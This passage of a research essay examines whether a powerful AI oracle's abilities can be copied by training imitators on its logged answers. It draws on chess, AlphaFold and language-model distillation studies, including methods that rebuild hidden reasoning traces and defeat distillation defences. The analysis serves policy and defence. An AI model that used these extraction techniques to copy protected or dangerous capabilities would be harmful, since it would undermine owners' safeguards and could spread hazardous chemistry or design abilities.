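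They suggest three reasons for the gap. People tend to resign lost games, while bots play on and sometimes escape. Most people on Lichess rarely play bots, so ratings in the two groups may not be comparable. The network also makes occasional tactical mistakes, which a bot may punish more severely than a person would. Chess masters who reviewed its games found that a single tactical blunder per game could explain most of its losses to bots, so these mistakes probably account for at least part of the gap.

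The rating against people also reflects a little help from Stockfish, the network's teacher. The network has no memory of earlier moves, and in overwhelmingly winning positions it sometimes switched between winning plans without completing any. If its five best moves all scored above 99% and Stockfish agreed, the bot played Stockfish's choice. This help came only in games that were practically won, though it must have prevented some draws. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) avoids the word "grandmaster" for networks of this kind. It points out that online ratings are well above those from face-to-face play, and that nobody has tested the networks at slow, classical time controls.

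The ratings against engines are more useful for judging how well the imitator copied its teacher, Stockfish, because both have one. Stockfish had a tournament rating of 2711 when it spent a twentieth of a second on each judgement, as it had when producing the labels. The imitator was rated 412 points lower and could expect about 9% of the points against it. Stockfish's rating rose to 2935 when it could divide about the same total time freely among the moves, and full engines given more time are stronger than that. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for its rival Leela Chess Zero in April 2026, on a separate scale.

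The copy was therefore much weaker than its teacher but still beat most of the people it played. That might be enough for someone who wants to copy a dangerous ability, since a poisoner needs a model that is better than human chemists but doesn't need one as good as the oracle.

### Scores and bare moves

In chess, a deliverables-only oracle would give only the best move, which is much less information than a winning chance for every legal move. Ruoss and colleagues also tested best moves alone, as one of three training targets for a network of 9 million parameters. The ratings in this table are relative to the network that learned only best moves.

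| Training target | Labels from 1 million games | Rating, same games | Rating, 40 million labels each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of each legal move | 1.6 billion | +492 | +252 |
| Score of the position | 55 million | +257 | +264 |
| Stockfish's best move | 55 million | 0 | 0 |

When all three networks learned from the same games, the best-move network finished 492 Elo points behind the one that had a score for every move. Some of that gap came from having fewer labels, because a position with 30 legal moves yields 30 scores but only one best move. With equal numbers of labels, the best-move network was still about 250 Elo points behind, so its expected score against the other network was only a fifth of the available game points.

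Ruoss and colleagues think networks trained on best moves play worse than those trained on scores mainly because a move carries less information than a score. Part of the difference may also come from how the networks play. A network trained on scores runs once for every possible move, which amounts to looking one move ahead, while a best-move network runs only once per turn.

A larger test of training on moves alone gave a much weaker result. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a 270-million-parameter network on Stockfish 16's best moves in about 525 million of the same positions. On Lichess, the network reached a rating of 1550 in bullet, an even faster form of chess, which put it ahead of 48.5% of players. In a tournament against deliberately weakened versions of Stockfish, it placed between skill levels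 2 and 3 on a scale that runs to 20.

The comparison is imperfect because Lichess rates bullet and blitz separately, and the bare-move network had no safeguard against illegal moves or drawing by repetition. But that network played like an average amateur even though it was the same size as the 2299-rated network and had the same teacher and nearly the same positions, so withholding the scores probably made a large difference.

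Leela Chess Zero, an open-source recreation of AlphaZero, provides further evidence. Its search visits promising moves more often than poor ones, and its network learns to predict the share of visits that each move received, as *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) explains. If a search spends 420 of its 600 visits on one move and 120 on another, the targets for those moves are 0.7 and 0.2. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a 191-million-parameter network on targets like these. It runs only once per turn, and it reached 2374 on the scale that Ruoss and colleagues used. A network can evidently play well without checking each move in turn, provided that its labels cover the alternatives. Ruoss and colleagues had suspected that such labels would close most of the gap between training on best moves and training on scores.

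An owner who relies on bare answers for protection would therefore have to refuse some questions that look harmless. A customer who can ask how good a position is can collect scores one at a time, as Ruoss and colleagues did with Stockfish. In the molecule example, the customer would ask the oracle how tightly each of the ten candidates binds, instead of which one binds best.

### How many answers, and to which questions

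Ruoss and colleagues also varied the size of the log. When trained on about 17 million labels from 10,000 games, networks with 7 million parameters or more began to memorise the data. This problem disappeared at 100,000 games (168 million labels), and puzzle accuracy rose further at a million games. On the full set of 15.3 billion labels, the tournament rating rose from 2025 for a network of 9 million parameters to 2259 at 136 million, but only to 2299 at 270 million. The researchers do not know whether more scale alone would close the gap with Stockfish.

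Better answers from Stockfish did not help a small imitator much. The 9-million-parameter network solved 84.0% of the puzzles when Stockfish had a twentieth of a second per judgement, and 83.3% when it had half a second. At that size, the imitator's capacity seems to have limited its performance, rather than the quality of the labels.

The choice of questions mattered far more. Common openings recur throughout the game records, and the researchers had removed the duplicates. When they instead sampled training positions as often as they occur in real games, puzzle accuracy fell from 83.3% to 49.9%. An outsider who only records everyday use of an oracle might therefore learn much less per answer than one who asks varied questions.

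All of these experiments depended on a teacher that anyone can run for free. Collecting 15.3 billion answers from the oracle, at the million questions a day assumed earlier, would take 42 years. But a trainer can keep improving the imitator's design after the log is complete. Monroe and colleagues represented each square of the board separately and let the network adjust which squares it relates to each other as the position changes. Small test networks that handled the squares this way were rated 83 points higher than ones using a standard method. Their large network outplays the 270-million-parameter network with less than a fiftieth of the computation per move.

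The imitator's design does not have to resemble the teacher's. Monroe and colleagues found in early experiments that their networks became almost equally strong whether the training games came from a network of the same design or from an older, quite different one. They concluded that the strength of the search mattered far more than the model behind it. Keeping an oracle's architecture secret would prevent the equation-solving attacks described earlier, but these results suggest it would do little to prevent ordinary imitation.

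### Unfamiliar positions

Mészáros and colleagues trained their bare-move network to see how far its learning would extend beyond the log. Stockfish 16 supplied the training labels, and the newer Stockfish 17 graded the network's moves. The researchers removed from the training data every position with more pieces of one type than a player starts with, such as three white queens, and every position in which a player has two bishops on squares of the same colour. They then tested the network on positions like these.

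The training data never stated the rules of chess, but about 97% of the network's moves in these unfamiliar positions were legal, compared with 100% in familiar ones. It chose Stockfish's top move in about 30% of the unfamiliar positions, compared with 56% of ordinary test positions. On artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, 90% of its moves were legal and 2% matched Stockfish's top move. It did better on unfamiliar puzzles, which have one clearly best move, and solved 54.7% of them completely, compared with 58.8% of ordinary puzzles.

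Results from whole games in chess variants were mixed. Chess960 shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start, so memorised openings are useless. The rating of Ruoss and colleagues' 9-million-parameter network dropped from 2054 to 1539. The bare-move network's Lichess rating hardly changed, at 1571 compared with 1550 in standard chess, but it fell from third to fifth of six in the tournament against weakened Stockfish engines. Mészáros and colleagues suspect that human opponents also lose their memorised openings in Chess960, whereas Stockfish searches as usual. If so, the network did play worse, but its Lichess rating stayed about the same because its human opponents played worse too.

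The hardest variant was Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them. The network still made legal moves 96% of the time, but it came last in the tournament, and only 8.4% of players had a lower Lichess rating.

In these tests, the network's answers still had the form of good answers after they had stopped being good. An imitator of a chemistry oracle might likewise propose a valid molecule that doesn't bind to an unusual target. This would limit what a thief could do with the copy, although the thief could still test the molecules in a laboratory and keep the ones that bind.

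### Imitating a search without searching

Leela's networks learn from the results of a search, and this training can recreate part of the search method in the network. Monroe and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Jenner and colleagues looked inside one of these networks and found evidence that it had learned to plan ahead. Nobody had built look-ahead into the network or shown it the move sequences the search had examined. It apparently learned to consider future moves because this helped it predict which moves the search would choose.

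Miłosz and colleagues give two reasons why imitating a search is still a poor proxy for playing without one. First, the target is slightly wrong. Visit counts record how often the search explored each move, which is only a rough guide to the move most likely to win for a player who cannot search. A sacrifice, for example, may be the best move only for someone who can calculate what follows. Second, the training games came from a player with search. The imitator plays without it and so reaches different positions, which causes the compounding errors described earlier.

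Miłosz and colleagues tried to correct both mismatches with reinforcement learning. They started from a Leela network that had learned from search results and had it play against itself without search for 2,000 training steps, rewarding it according to each game's result. A penalty discouraged it from abandoning moves that the original network had rated as promising. Its accuracy rose from 93.9% to 94.9% on a set of 100,000 puzzles, and from 77% to 81% on forced mates in four moves.

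Playing strength hardly changed. The version with 94.9% accuracy gained about 12 Elo points, and the best version gained 17, with a margin of error of 8. The researchers warn that even the gain of 17 may be an overestimate, because they picked the best of many versions.

The puzzle results help explain why the improvement was small. The original network chose a wrong move in 6,840 puzzle positions, and in 71% of them the right move was its second choice. Training corrected 1,595 of these errors, but none of the 390 in which the original network had given the right move less than a 5% chance. The network learned to choose good moves that it had already nearly chosen, which is elicitation more than learning a new ability. But training lasted only 2,000 steps, and a longer run might teach new abilities, since AlphaZero learned everything it knew by playing against itself.

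Testing a copy on held-out questions can give a misleading measure of its ability. In a control experiment, Miłosz and colleagues trained the same network directly on puzzle solutions. Its accuracy on new puzzles rose to 96.8%, the best result in the study, but its playing strength fell by 258 points. The network had become worse at quiet positions, which have no single winning move and are common in whole games. An imitator of an oracle could likewise do well on a test of isolated questions with clear answers and badly on a long project.

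A trainer can also give the copy a search of its own. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, a 2026 study that used limited computing power, describes a network rated 1,658 on the study's own scale when it plays without search. With 100,000 searches per move, which takes an estimated five seconds or less on a consumer graphics card, the network's rating rises to 3,251. A much smaller imitator of that network reached 2,873 with the same number of searches.

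Monroe and colleagues saw a similar effect in Leela, a top chess engine. The engine is more than 100 rating points stronger with their network than with an older one of about the same size, and it has used networks of this design to beat Stockfish in several online tournaments. An imitator of a search can thus become part of an even stronger searcher. This is easy in chess because a computer can apply the rules exactly and try millions of continuations. Someone with an imitator of a chemistry oracle would need a good simulator or a laboratory to do the same.

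### AlphaFold's predictions as training data

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and knowing the shape helps biologists understand what the protein does. Determining one shape experimentally can take months or years, and by 2021 laboratories had done it for about 100,000 different proteins. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) presented AlphaFold 2, a network that predicts the positions of a protein's atoms from its sequence of amino acids. In a blind test on newly solved structures, its median error along the chain's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method had a median error of 2.8 ångströms.

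AlphaFold 2 learned partly from predicted structures. Its developers trained a first network on experimental data and used it to predict the structures of about 350,000 varied protein sequences. They mixed the high-confidence predictions with the experimental structures and trained a new network of the same design from scratch. The new network saw only parts of the available information about each protein, which made it hard to repeat the first network's answers. Jumper and colleagues report that this self-distillation considerably improved accuracy. The first network's answers were useful even though its design was no more capable than its imitator's.

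Outside groups then had far more predictions to work with. *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database in 2024* (Varadi, Bertoni and colleagues, 2023) describes a public collection of predictions covering more than 214 million sequences. Each prediction comes with a confidence score, which trainers use to discard doubtful answers. A strict deliverables-only oracle would not output this score, so a trainer would need another way to find the oracle's mistakes.

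The best evidence that these answers can replace some built-in expertise is Apple's *SimpleFold* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025). AlphaFold 2 has specialised components for comparing related proteins and for keeping the distances between amino acids consistent. SimpleFold leaves these out and uses a general-purpose transformer, the type of network behind language models. Its largest version, with 3 billion parameters, was trained on about 9 million predicted structures and 160,000 experimental ones, and its accuracy was competitive with that of the best specialised models. SimpleFold also uses a separate model that had already learned patterns in protein sequences, so the predicted structures were not its only source of knowledge.

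ByteDance used even more predictions. Its researchers reasoned that AlphaFold 3 needs more data than AlphaFold 2 because its developers had replaced some of the built-in geometry with a general-purpose network. *SeedFold* (2025) describes a training set of 26.5 million structures, 147 times the number that came from experiments. About 3.3 million came from the public database. The researchers produced another 23 million by running AlphaFold 2's published weights on sequences, many of them from environmental microbes. The model outperforms AlphaFold 3 on most protein tasks, but it also has a wider network, and one version uses a new attention mechanism, so its lead can't be attributed to the predictions alone.

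SeedFold still drew half of its training examples from the 180,000 experimental structures, so each of them came up about 146 times as often as a predicted one. SimpleFold was also trained on both kinds of data, as was the structure predictor described in *IntFold* (2025). These projects show that trainers can extend a skill with a teacher's answers when they already have a lot of independent data. They do not show how well predicted structures would work alone, which matters because an oracle would be most valuable in fields where people have little data of their own.

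### Using the pairs in reverse

Protein designers start from a shape and need a sequence that will fold into it, a problem called inverse folding. AlphaFold predicts shapes from sequences, but a trainer can swap its inputs and outputs so that a new model learns to predict the natural sequence from the predicted shape. The best-known model of this kind, ESM-IF1, learned from 12 million AlphaFold 2 predictions and a standard set of experimental structures, according to *Reinforcement learning on structure-conditioned categorical diffusion for protein inverse folding* (2024). The swap has the advantage that the target is a real sequence even if the predicted shape contains errors.

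An owner who judges the danger of each question separately can miss the danger of a model trained on the answers. For example, an oracle might agree to estimate how toxic a given molecule is, which is useful for drug safety. A trainer could then reverse the logged pairs of molecules and estimates to build a model that proposes molecules with a chosen toxicity, even though the oracle had never answered a design question.

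Inverse folding may be learnable from far fewer than 12 million predictions. The same 2024 paper describes a smaller model, trained on 100,000 structures from the AlphaFold Database, that approached ESM-IF1's performance on most tests and exceeded it on one. Increasing the training set from 18,000 structures to 100,000 clearly helped, but the next several million seem to have added relatively little.

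*AntiFold* (2024) directly measured the gain from training on predicted structures. Its model suggests amino acids for antibodies, the proteins that the immune system uses to recognise invaders. The researchers measured how often it correctly identified the amino acids in an antibody's most variable loop. Accuracy was 54.4% after training on experimental structures alone and 58.4% when predicted ones were included. There were 2,074 experimental structures in total and 147,458 predicted ones, about 71 times as many. The predictions came from a specialised program called ABodyBuilder2, not AlphaFold.

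Starting from ESM-IF1 made a bigger difference than the added predictions. A model trained without that start scored only 31.5%. ESM-IF1 had learned from 12 million AlphaFold predictions as well as from experimental data, so some of the benefit of those predictions probably carried over to antibodies. The experiment does not separate that benefit from the contribution of the experimental data.

*AlphaFold Database Debiasing for Robust Inverse Folding* (2025) compared inverse-folding models trained on experimental structures, on AlphaFold's predictions and on corrected predictions. When tested on AlphaFold predictions, the models trained on uncorrected predictions consistently did best. The paper concludes that AlphaFold's structures share a pattern that models readily learn but that may not match real proteins exactly. A trainer who tested an imitator only against the teacher's own answers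 could therefore mistake agreement with the teacher for accuracy. Protein researchers can avoid this by testing on experimental structures.

### Permission to train on the answers

Google DeepMind offers AlphaFold 3 through the AlphaFold Server website, whose terms of use forbid training similar structure predictors on the results. Predictions from the older AlphaFold 2 are openly available, and anyone can generate more with the published weights.

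The predicted structures in ByteDance's training data all came from AlphaFold 2, but its model still overtook AlphaFold 3 on most protein tasks. The restriction on AlphaFold 3's answers did not prevent this, because AlphaFold 2's answers, the experimental record and a better network were enough. Restricting an oracle's answers could likewise fail to stop imitators if an earlier, weaker oracle had already answered millions of questions in public.

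## Experiments with language models, with and without the reasoning

Large language models are closer to an oracle than chess engines or AlphaFold in that they can answer many kinds of questions, though the teachers in the experiments below were not superhuman in the way that Stockfish is. With language models, researchers can also train the imitator on the teacher's answers with the full reasoning trace, with a summary of it, or with no reasoning, and then measure how much of the teacher's ability the imitator acquires.

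### Imitating ChatGPT in 2023

In early 2023 several groups trained small open models on ChatGPT's replies and announced that they had nearly matched it. Vicuna's developers claimed their model had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested the idea in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained base models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on about 50,000 conversations that users had posted on ShareGPT and about 37,000 examples from other public sources. ChatGPT did not yet write a hidden reasoning trace, so the imitators were trained on visible replies alone.

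About 70 crowd workers compared the imitators with ChatGPT on 255 new prompts, without knowing which reply came from which model. They rated about 70% of the imitators' replies as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But the imitators did no better than the base models they started from, and sometimes did worse, on three automatic tests: MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), Natural Questions (factual questions about Wikipedia topics) and HumanEval (short programming problems).

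The imitators had learned ChatGPT's style. When the researchers asked how one family of reinforcement-learning algorithms improves on an older one, ChatGPT wrote an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary, and was mostly right. The imitator's answer had the same layout and confident tone, but its content was completely wrong. A crowd worker without specialist knowledge could easily prefer the imitator's answer.

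Gudibande and colleagues got much better results from a narrower experiment. They had ChatGPT write about 6,000 question-answer pairs in the style of Natural Questions, starting from ten examples. An imitator trained only on these pairs improved greatly on the real Natural Questions test and came close to ChatGPT's accuracy. The pairs were too few to contain many of the facts in the test, so the imitator was probably learning to give short factual answers from knowledge its base model already had, which would make this a case of elicitation.

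Gudibande and colleagues thought broad imitation had failed because ChatGPT had learned far more from the web than the base models had, and the imitation data, a thousandth the size of a base model's original training set, was too small to close that gap. They recommended building better base models instead.

### DeepSeek-R1's visible reasoning

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. R1 shows all of its reasoning, including false starts. DeepSeek used it to produce about 800,000 training examples, roughly three quarters of them with reasoning, and trained six smaller open models on them without using reinforcement learning. The 32-billion-parameter imitator solved 72.6% of the problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead applied reinforcement learning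 directly to the same base model, without R1's examples, the resulting model solved 47%.

R1's imitators made large gains in problem solving, while ChatGPT's had made none. The traces may not explain the whole gap, because by 2025 the base models were also much stronger and DeepSeek's training set was about nine times as large as the one from 2023. To find out what the reasoning contributes, an experimenter has to keep the teacher, the questions and the base model the same and remove only the traces.

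### The same teacher without its traces

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) did this with R1 as the teacher in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*. They took 10,000 questions on mathematics, science, programming and logic from a public collection. Their imitators were Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which the developers had already tuned to follow instructions.

The table shows the percentage of problems each imitator solved. MATH500 contains competition mathematics problems, and JEEBench contains difficult physics, chemistry and mathematics problems. The rows on rebuilt reasoning show the results of a method explained below.

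| Training data | Qwen, MATH500 | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, MATH500 | Llama, JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned model) | 71.2 | 28.3 | 42.1 | 16.6 |
| R1's answers only | 61.0 | 21.6 | 44.0 | 17.2 |
| R1's answers, reasoning rebuilt with a weak helper | 66.4 | 29.7 | 44.8 | 16.3 |
| R1's answers, reasoning rebuilt with a strong helper | 74.1 | 33.2 | 62.0 | 25.2 |
| R1's answers and true traces | 72.2 | 43.7 | 59.6 | 23.8 |

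Answer-only training lowered Qwen's MATH500 score from 71.2% to 61.0%. Training on R1's true traces gave 72.2%, only one point above the original score. Zhang and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers had already optimised it for this benchmark, in which case almost any retraining could lower its score somewhat.

Qwen had more room to improve on JEEBench, where training on R1's true traces raised its score from 28.3% to 43.7%, closing about a quarter of the gap to R1's 87.1%. Training on the answers alone lowered it to 21.6%. On MATH500, Llama gained about two points from R1's answers and more than 17 from its traces.

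R1's answers may still have contained something worth learning. A model tuned to follow instructions normally works through a problem in its reply, and an imitator trained on terse answers may lose that habit. Zhang and colleagues saw larger drops when the teacher was GPT-5.4 mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI. Llama fell to 13.0% on MATH500, and Qwen's score on the programming test LiveCodeBench fell from 28.9% to 0.8%. The form of Qwen's replies probably changed in a way the test could not handle, since ten thousand examples can hardly have erased its ability to program. A competent trainer would notice this and change the training method, so an oracle's owner should not treat such scores as a measure of how little an imitator can learn from answers.

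### Reasoning written after the fact

In Zhang and colleagues' own method, another model writes the missing reasoning. This helper must be a reasoning model whose traces the trainer can see, but it can be much weaker than the teacher.

1. The trainer puts 10,000 questions to the helper and records each question x, reasoning trace t and answer y.
2. A separate model, the writer, learns to produce the trace from the question and the answer together. Its loss is −log P(t | x, y).
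3. The trainer puts 10,000 different questions to the teacher and keeps only the answers. The writer then invents a trace for each one.
4. The imitator trains on the teacher's questions, with the invented trace followed by the teacher's answer as its target.

The method might work because explaining a known answer is easier than finding it. In one published example, the problem is to find the number k that makes k(1, 2) + (−3, 2) parallel to (1, 2) − 3(−3, 2). GPT-5.4 mini's answer takes a few lines to compute both vectors, set their components in proportion and arrive at k = −1/3. The writer turned this answer and a short summary of the hidden reasoning into a long monologue that first works out what "parallel" requires and later checks whether opposite directions count. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether GPT-5.4 mini reasoned like this, but that doesn't matter to the trainer as long as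 the imitator learns something from the monologue.

The writer does learn what reasoning looks like from the helper's traces. R1's real traces averaged 6,131 tokens. Given only R1's answers, a writer trained on the weak helper's traces produced 5,434 tokens per question, while the same model without that training produced about 1,040.

With the strong helper, rebuilt reasoning raised Qwen to 74.1% on MATH500, above the 72.2% it reached with R1's true traces. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to detours in R1's real reasoning, which a writer model that already knows the answer can leave out. But their strong helper was R1, so the writer model had been trained on 10,000 of R1's traces, which an owner who hides the reasoning would withhold. Much of the gain may therefore have come from the helper's reasoning and not from the answers.

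The weak helper is a fairer test, and the results are much less impressive. Qwen reached 66.4% on MATH500, above the 61.0% from answers alone but below the 71.2% it scored before any training. On JEEBench it beat its untuned score by 1.4 points. Llama gained 2.7 points on MATH500 and lost 0.3 on JEEBench. Training therefore brought little overall benefit on these tests. But even this helper, the smallest of DeepSeek's distilled models, had learned from R1. It solved 81.4% of MATH500 itself, higher than any of Qwen's scores in the table.

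In the experiments with GPT-5.4 mini, R1 served as the helper. Zhang and colleagues also trained Qwen directly on R1's traces, without using GPT-5.4 mini, and it scored 72.2% on MATH500 and 43.7% on JEEBench. When trained on reasoning rebuilt from GPT-5.4 mini's answers, without summaries, Qwen scored 71.8% and 41.6%. GPT-5.4 mini's answers therefore added nothing measurable to what Qwen could learn from R1 alone.

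R1 is about as good as GPT-5.4 mini on these tests, so there was little to add. Zhang and colleagues expect their method to be most useful when the teacher is far ahead of any available helper, as an oracle would be. That is plausible, but only one experiment combined a much weaker helper with bare answers, and in it Qwen scored 66.4%.

### Later attempts with other writers

Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation*, thought that a writer trained on a single helper would fail to capture how other teachers reason. They used four families of open models as helpers. For each question and final response, they showed the writer the trace that had really preceded the response, z⁺, and a substitute, z⁻, that a model had made up to fit it. They trained the writer with the loss

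−log σ(β[log(R(z⁺)/R₀(z⁺)) − log(R(z⁻)/R₀(z⁻))]),

where R is the probability that the writer gives to a trace, R₀ is the probability before this training, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls when the writer makes the real trace more likely relative to the substitute. To do this well, it has to pick up clues in the response about the reasoning behind it.

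They then trained an imitator with 1.5 billion parameters on about 5,000 examples. With the commercial model GPT-5.6-Luna as the teacher, training on rebuilt reasoning beat training on answers alone by 8.93 points on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and by 6.40 points on MATH500. With open teachers, whose true traces were available, training on rebuilt reasoning did better than training on the true traces in 10 of 12 comparisons on mathematics and science.

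These were single runs. Before training, the imitator scored only 3.5% on GPQA, a four-option science test on which random guessing would score 25%, so it was evidently failing to give usable answers. Even after training on rebuilt traces, it stayed below the guessing rate. Some of its improvement in mathematics may also have come from learning to answer in the expected form. Learning the form explains less of the lead over answer-only training, because an imitator can learn it from the answers too.

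Shen and colleagues also tested whether a final response contains clues to the reasoning. For each problem, the writer produced one trace from a model's own response and another from a different model's response that reached the same result. A judge model then decided which trace was more like the first model's real reasoning. It preferred the one based on the first model's response in 57% to 65% of comparisons, with ties counted as half. The figure was about 61% for MiMo, a family that the writer had never trained on. So the wording, notation and choice of steps in a response reveal a little about how the model reasoned. An owner could remove these clues by releasing only the result, since two models that agreed on it would then give identical answers.

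The customer may be able to get more clues into the answer by asking for it in a particular form. In *RECAST*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried three published tricks for making a model reveal its hidden reasoning. None worked on Claude Sonnet 5.5, though they tested each on only one or two questions. They then built a system in which a second model writes the reasoning from the final answer. The system prompts the teacher model to include its working in the answer, for example as a dialogue in which a teacher and a student derive and check a solution, or two programmers write code together. They checked the system on a single MATH500 problem and reported no benchmark scores for an imitator, so the paper is not evidence that the rebuilt traces help. It does suggest that hiding the trace achieves little if customers can ask for an answer that includes the working.

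### TraceForge and the teacher's own reasoning

*TraceForge* (Wang, 2026) makes the stronger claim that rewritten reasoning can be better training material than the teacher's own. The suggested reason is that an imitator may learn more easily from reasoning in the style of its own model family, even when the answers come from elsewhere.

Wang's writer learned from the traces of Qwen3.8-Max, a large model from the imitator's family. A second model, the critic, learned to tell real traces from the writer's, and the writer then trained for five rounds to fool it. The teacher was Anthropic's Fable 5, and the log consisted of 5,000 turns from coding sessions. One imitator with 9 billion parameters trained on Fable 5's reasoning and answers. Another trained on the same answers with the reasoning rewritten. The imitator trained on rewritten reasoning scored 68.3% on the programming test HumanEval+,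 compared with 64.6% for the other, and 59.5% compared with 52.4% on a similar test, MBPP+.

Wang ran each condition only once, and the scores swung widely during training. The imitator with Fable 5's own reasoning scored 66.5% on HumanEval+ after 600 steps, 33.5% after 1,200 and 64.6% at the end. The imitator with rewritten reasoning was ten points behind at 600 steps and finished ahead by six problems out of 164. The result on MBPP+ is more believable because the lead held at all five checkpoints.

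It is also unclear whether the rewritten reasoning was compared with full reasoning or with summaries. The Fable 5 traces came from a public dataset, and Wang writes that the strongest models return at most a short summary of their reasoning. If the dataset contains summaries, the experiment shows only that a full-length invented trace can work better than a summary. Wang also promotes a service that supplies rewritten traces, which is a reason to want independent confirmation.

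The experiment's most serious gap for judging a deliverables-only policy is that it never trains the imitator on answers alone. It also doesn't report the imitator's score before training, so nobody can tell how much of the final ability came from Fable 5's answers. When the imitator trained on Qwen3.8-Max's reasoning and answers to the same prompts, it scored 47.0% on HumanEval+ and 24.6% on MBPP+, far below its scores with Fable 5's answers and Qwen-style reasoning. This suggests that Fable 5's answers, unlike GPT-5.4 mini's, contributed something that the helper could not. But the imitator trained on Qwen3.8-Max increasingly got stuck in repetitive loops, so its low scores may reflect a training failure more than a poor teacher.

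Wang reran Zhang and colleagues' method for comparison, as did Shen and colleagues, and it did badly both times. In Shen and colleagues' rerun, on answers from a DeepSeek model, the imitator scored 28.5% on GSM8K, compared with 27.2% for the untuned model. In Wang's rerun, on answers from GPT-6.1-SOL, the imitator scored 3.7% on HumanEval+, compared with 59.2% when it was trained on Wang's own traces for those answers. Researchers tend to put less effort into tuning a rival method than their own, but the differences are still large. They make it hard to give a single figure for what an imitator can learn from answers plus invented reasoning, because too much depends on who writes the reasoning.

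### Summaries in place of full traces

Commercial developers often return a summary of the reasoning along with the answer, which gives a trainer more to work with than the answer alone. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) compares training on summaries with training on exact reasoning traces. According to O'Shei's summary of the result in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026), imitators trained on exact traces outperformed those trained on high-level summaries on coding and defensive security tasks, both after the initial distillation and after a light round of reinforcement learning.

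The detail about reinforcement learning matters because researchers usually test an imitator straight after distillation, whereas a serious competitor would keep training it. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*. In their experiments, distillation followed by reinforcement learning worked better than either alone.

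They explain this with pass@k, the probability that a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts. Distillation raised pass@k for large k, so the imitator could now occasionally solve problems it couldn't solve before. Reinforcement learning then made it solve them more reliably. If this is right, a rebuilt trace only has to help the imitator reach the right answer often enough for reinforcement learning to reward it.

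To test this, they gave summaries and final answers to a small model with no special training and asked it to expand them into full reasoning traces. The imitator was a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and the teacher was an open model whose true traces were available. Right after distillation, the imitator trained on expanded summaries did worse than the one trained on the true traces. After reinforcement learning, the two did essentially equally well on the harder mathematics tests.

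The commercial models Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini gave similar results. The researchers could make the same comparison for these models because they had obtained the hidden traces through a security flaw, which they reported to the companies.

This seems to contradict OpenAI's finding that exact traces keep their advantage, but differences between the experiments could explain it. By O'Shei's description, OpenAI's imitators trained on the summaries themselves, while Javaheri and colleagues expanded the summaries first. Expansion made a large difference when Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen on GPT-5.4 mini's summaries and answers. Qwen scored 19.8% on MATH500 with the original summaries and 73.2% with summaries expanded by a writer trained on the weak helper.

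The tasks were different too. Javaheri and colleagues tested only mathematics, with imitators of at most 3 billion parameters. Reasoning about a long software task may be harder to reconstruct from a summary than a page of algebra.

Summaries also explain much of what Zhang and colleagues achieved with the weak helper. With R1 as the teacher, adding a summary to each answer raised Qwen's JEEBench score from 29.7% to 36.3%, eight percentage points above the untuned model. An owner who sends out only deliverables would also withhold the summaries, which were the most useful training material in these experiments after the traces.

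### Answers that contain their own working

Even the answer-only experiments revealed more than a strict deliverables policy would allow. GPT-5.4 mini's reply to the vector problem included the algebra, whereas a bare "k = −1/3" would have given the writer the result without the method. In the TraceForge experiment, the log contained code, the teacher's tool calls and their results, so much of the work was visible even with the reasoning removed.

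A deliverable such as a proof or a program shows much of its own derivation. Javaheri and colleagues note that an owner cannot hide the derivation by leaving out steps, because a mathematician who wants a proof needs every step as much as someone copying the model does. In mathematics and software, then, a trainer who got only deliverables from the oracle would be more like someone with answers and summaries than someone with bare results. The trainer would not see the oracle's false starts, but Zhang and colleagues think false starts made R1's true traces harder to learn from.

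For short programs, code alone may be a better training target than code with reasoning. In one variation, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama on only GPT-5.4 mini's code for programming questions and kept the invented reasoning for everything else. Llama's score on HumanEval+, which asks for short functions, rose from 20.7% to 51.2%. Its score on LiveCodeBench, where the problems are longer and have more constraints, fell from 10.0% to 5.3%.

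The experiments with language models offer the least evidence about short answers that show none of the work behind them, such as a molecule, a chess move or a number. These answers most resemble the deliverables the policy relies on. The answer-only arms come closest to testing this case, but their answers contained some working, so they probably overstate what an imitator would learn from the result alone. In chess, a network trained on half a billion of Stockfish's best moves played like an average amateur.

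A trainer can also use short answers as an answer key instead of training the model to imitate them. In STaR (Zelikman et al., 2022), a model reasons through each question itself. The trainer then keeps the attempts that reach the correct answer and trains the model on them. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers works in much the same way. Someone with a log of an oracle's results could do this without seeing any of the oracle's reasoning, and the imitator would develop its own method.

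The imitator has to reach the oracle's answer some of the time. With ten candidate molecules, it would guess right one time in ten, so many of the attempts the trainer kept would contain bad reasoning. If the task were to design a molecule from scratch, the imitator might never produce the oracle's answer, and the trainer would need a laboratory test to reward other molecules that work.

When the model cannot solve a question, STaR shows it the correct answer and asks for reasoning that leads there. This brings back the problem of invented reasoning. A 2026 study by Lee and colleagues, which Shen and colleagues cite, also found that telling a model to justify a given answer can make its traces worse for distillation. An answer key is therefore most useful on questions the imitator can already solve occasionally, but a superintelligent oracle's most valuable answers would often be to questions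 the imitator cannot solve.

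## How the number of answers and the gap in ability limit the copy

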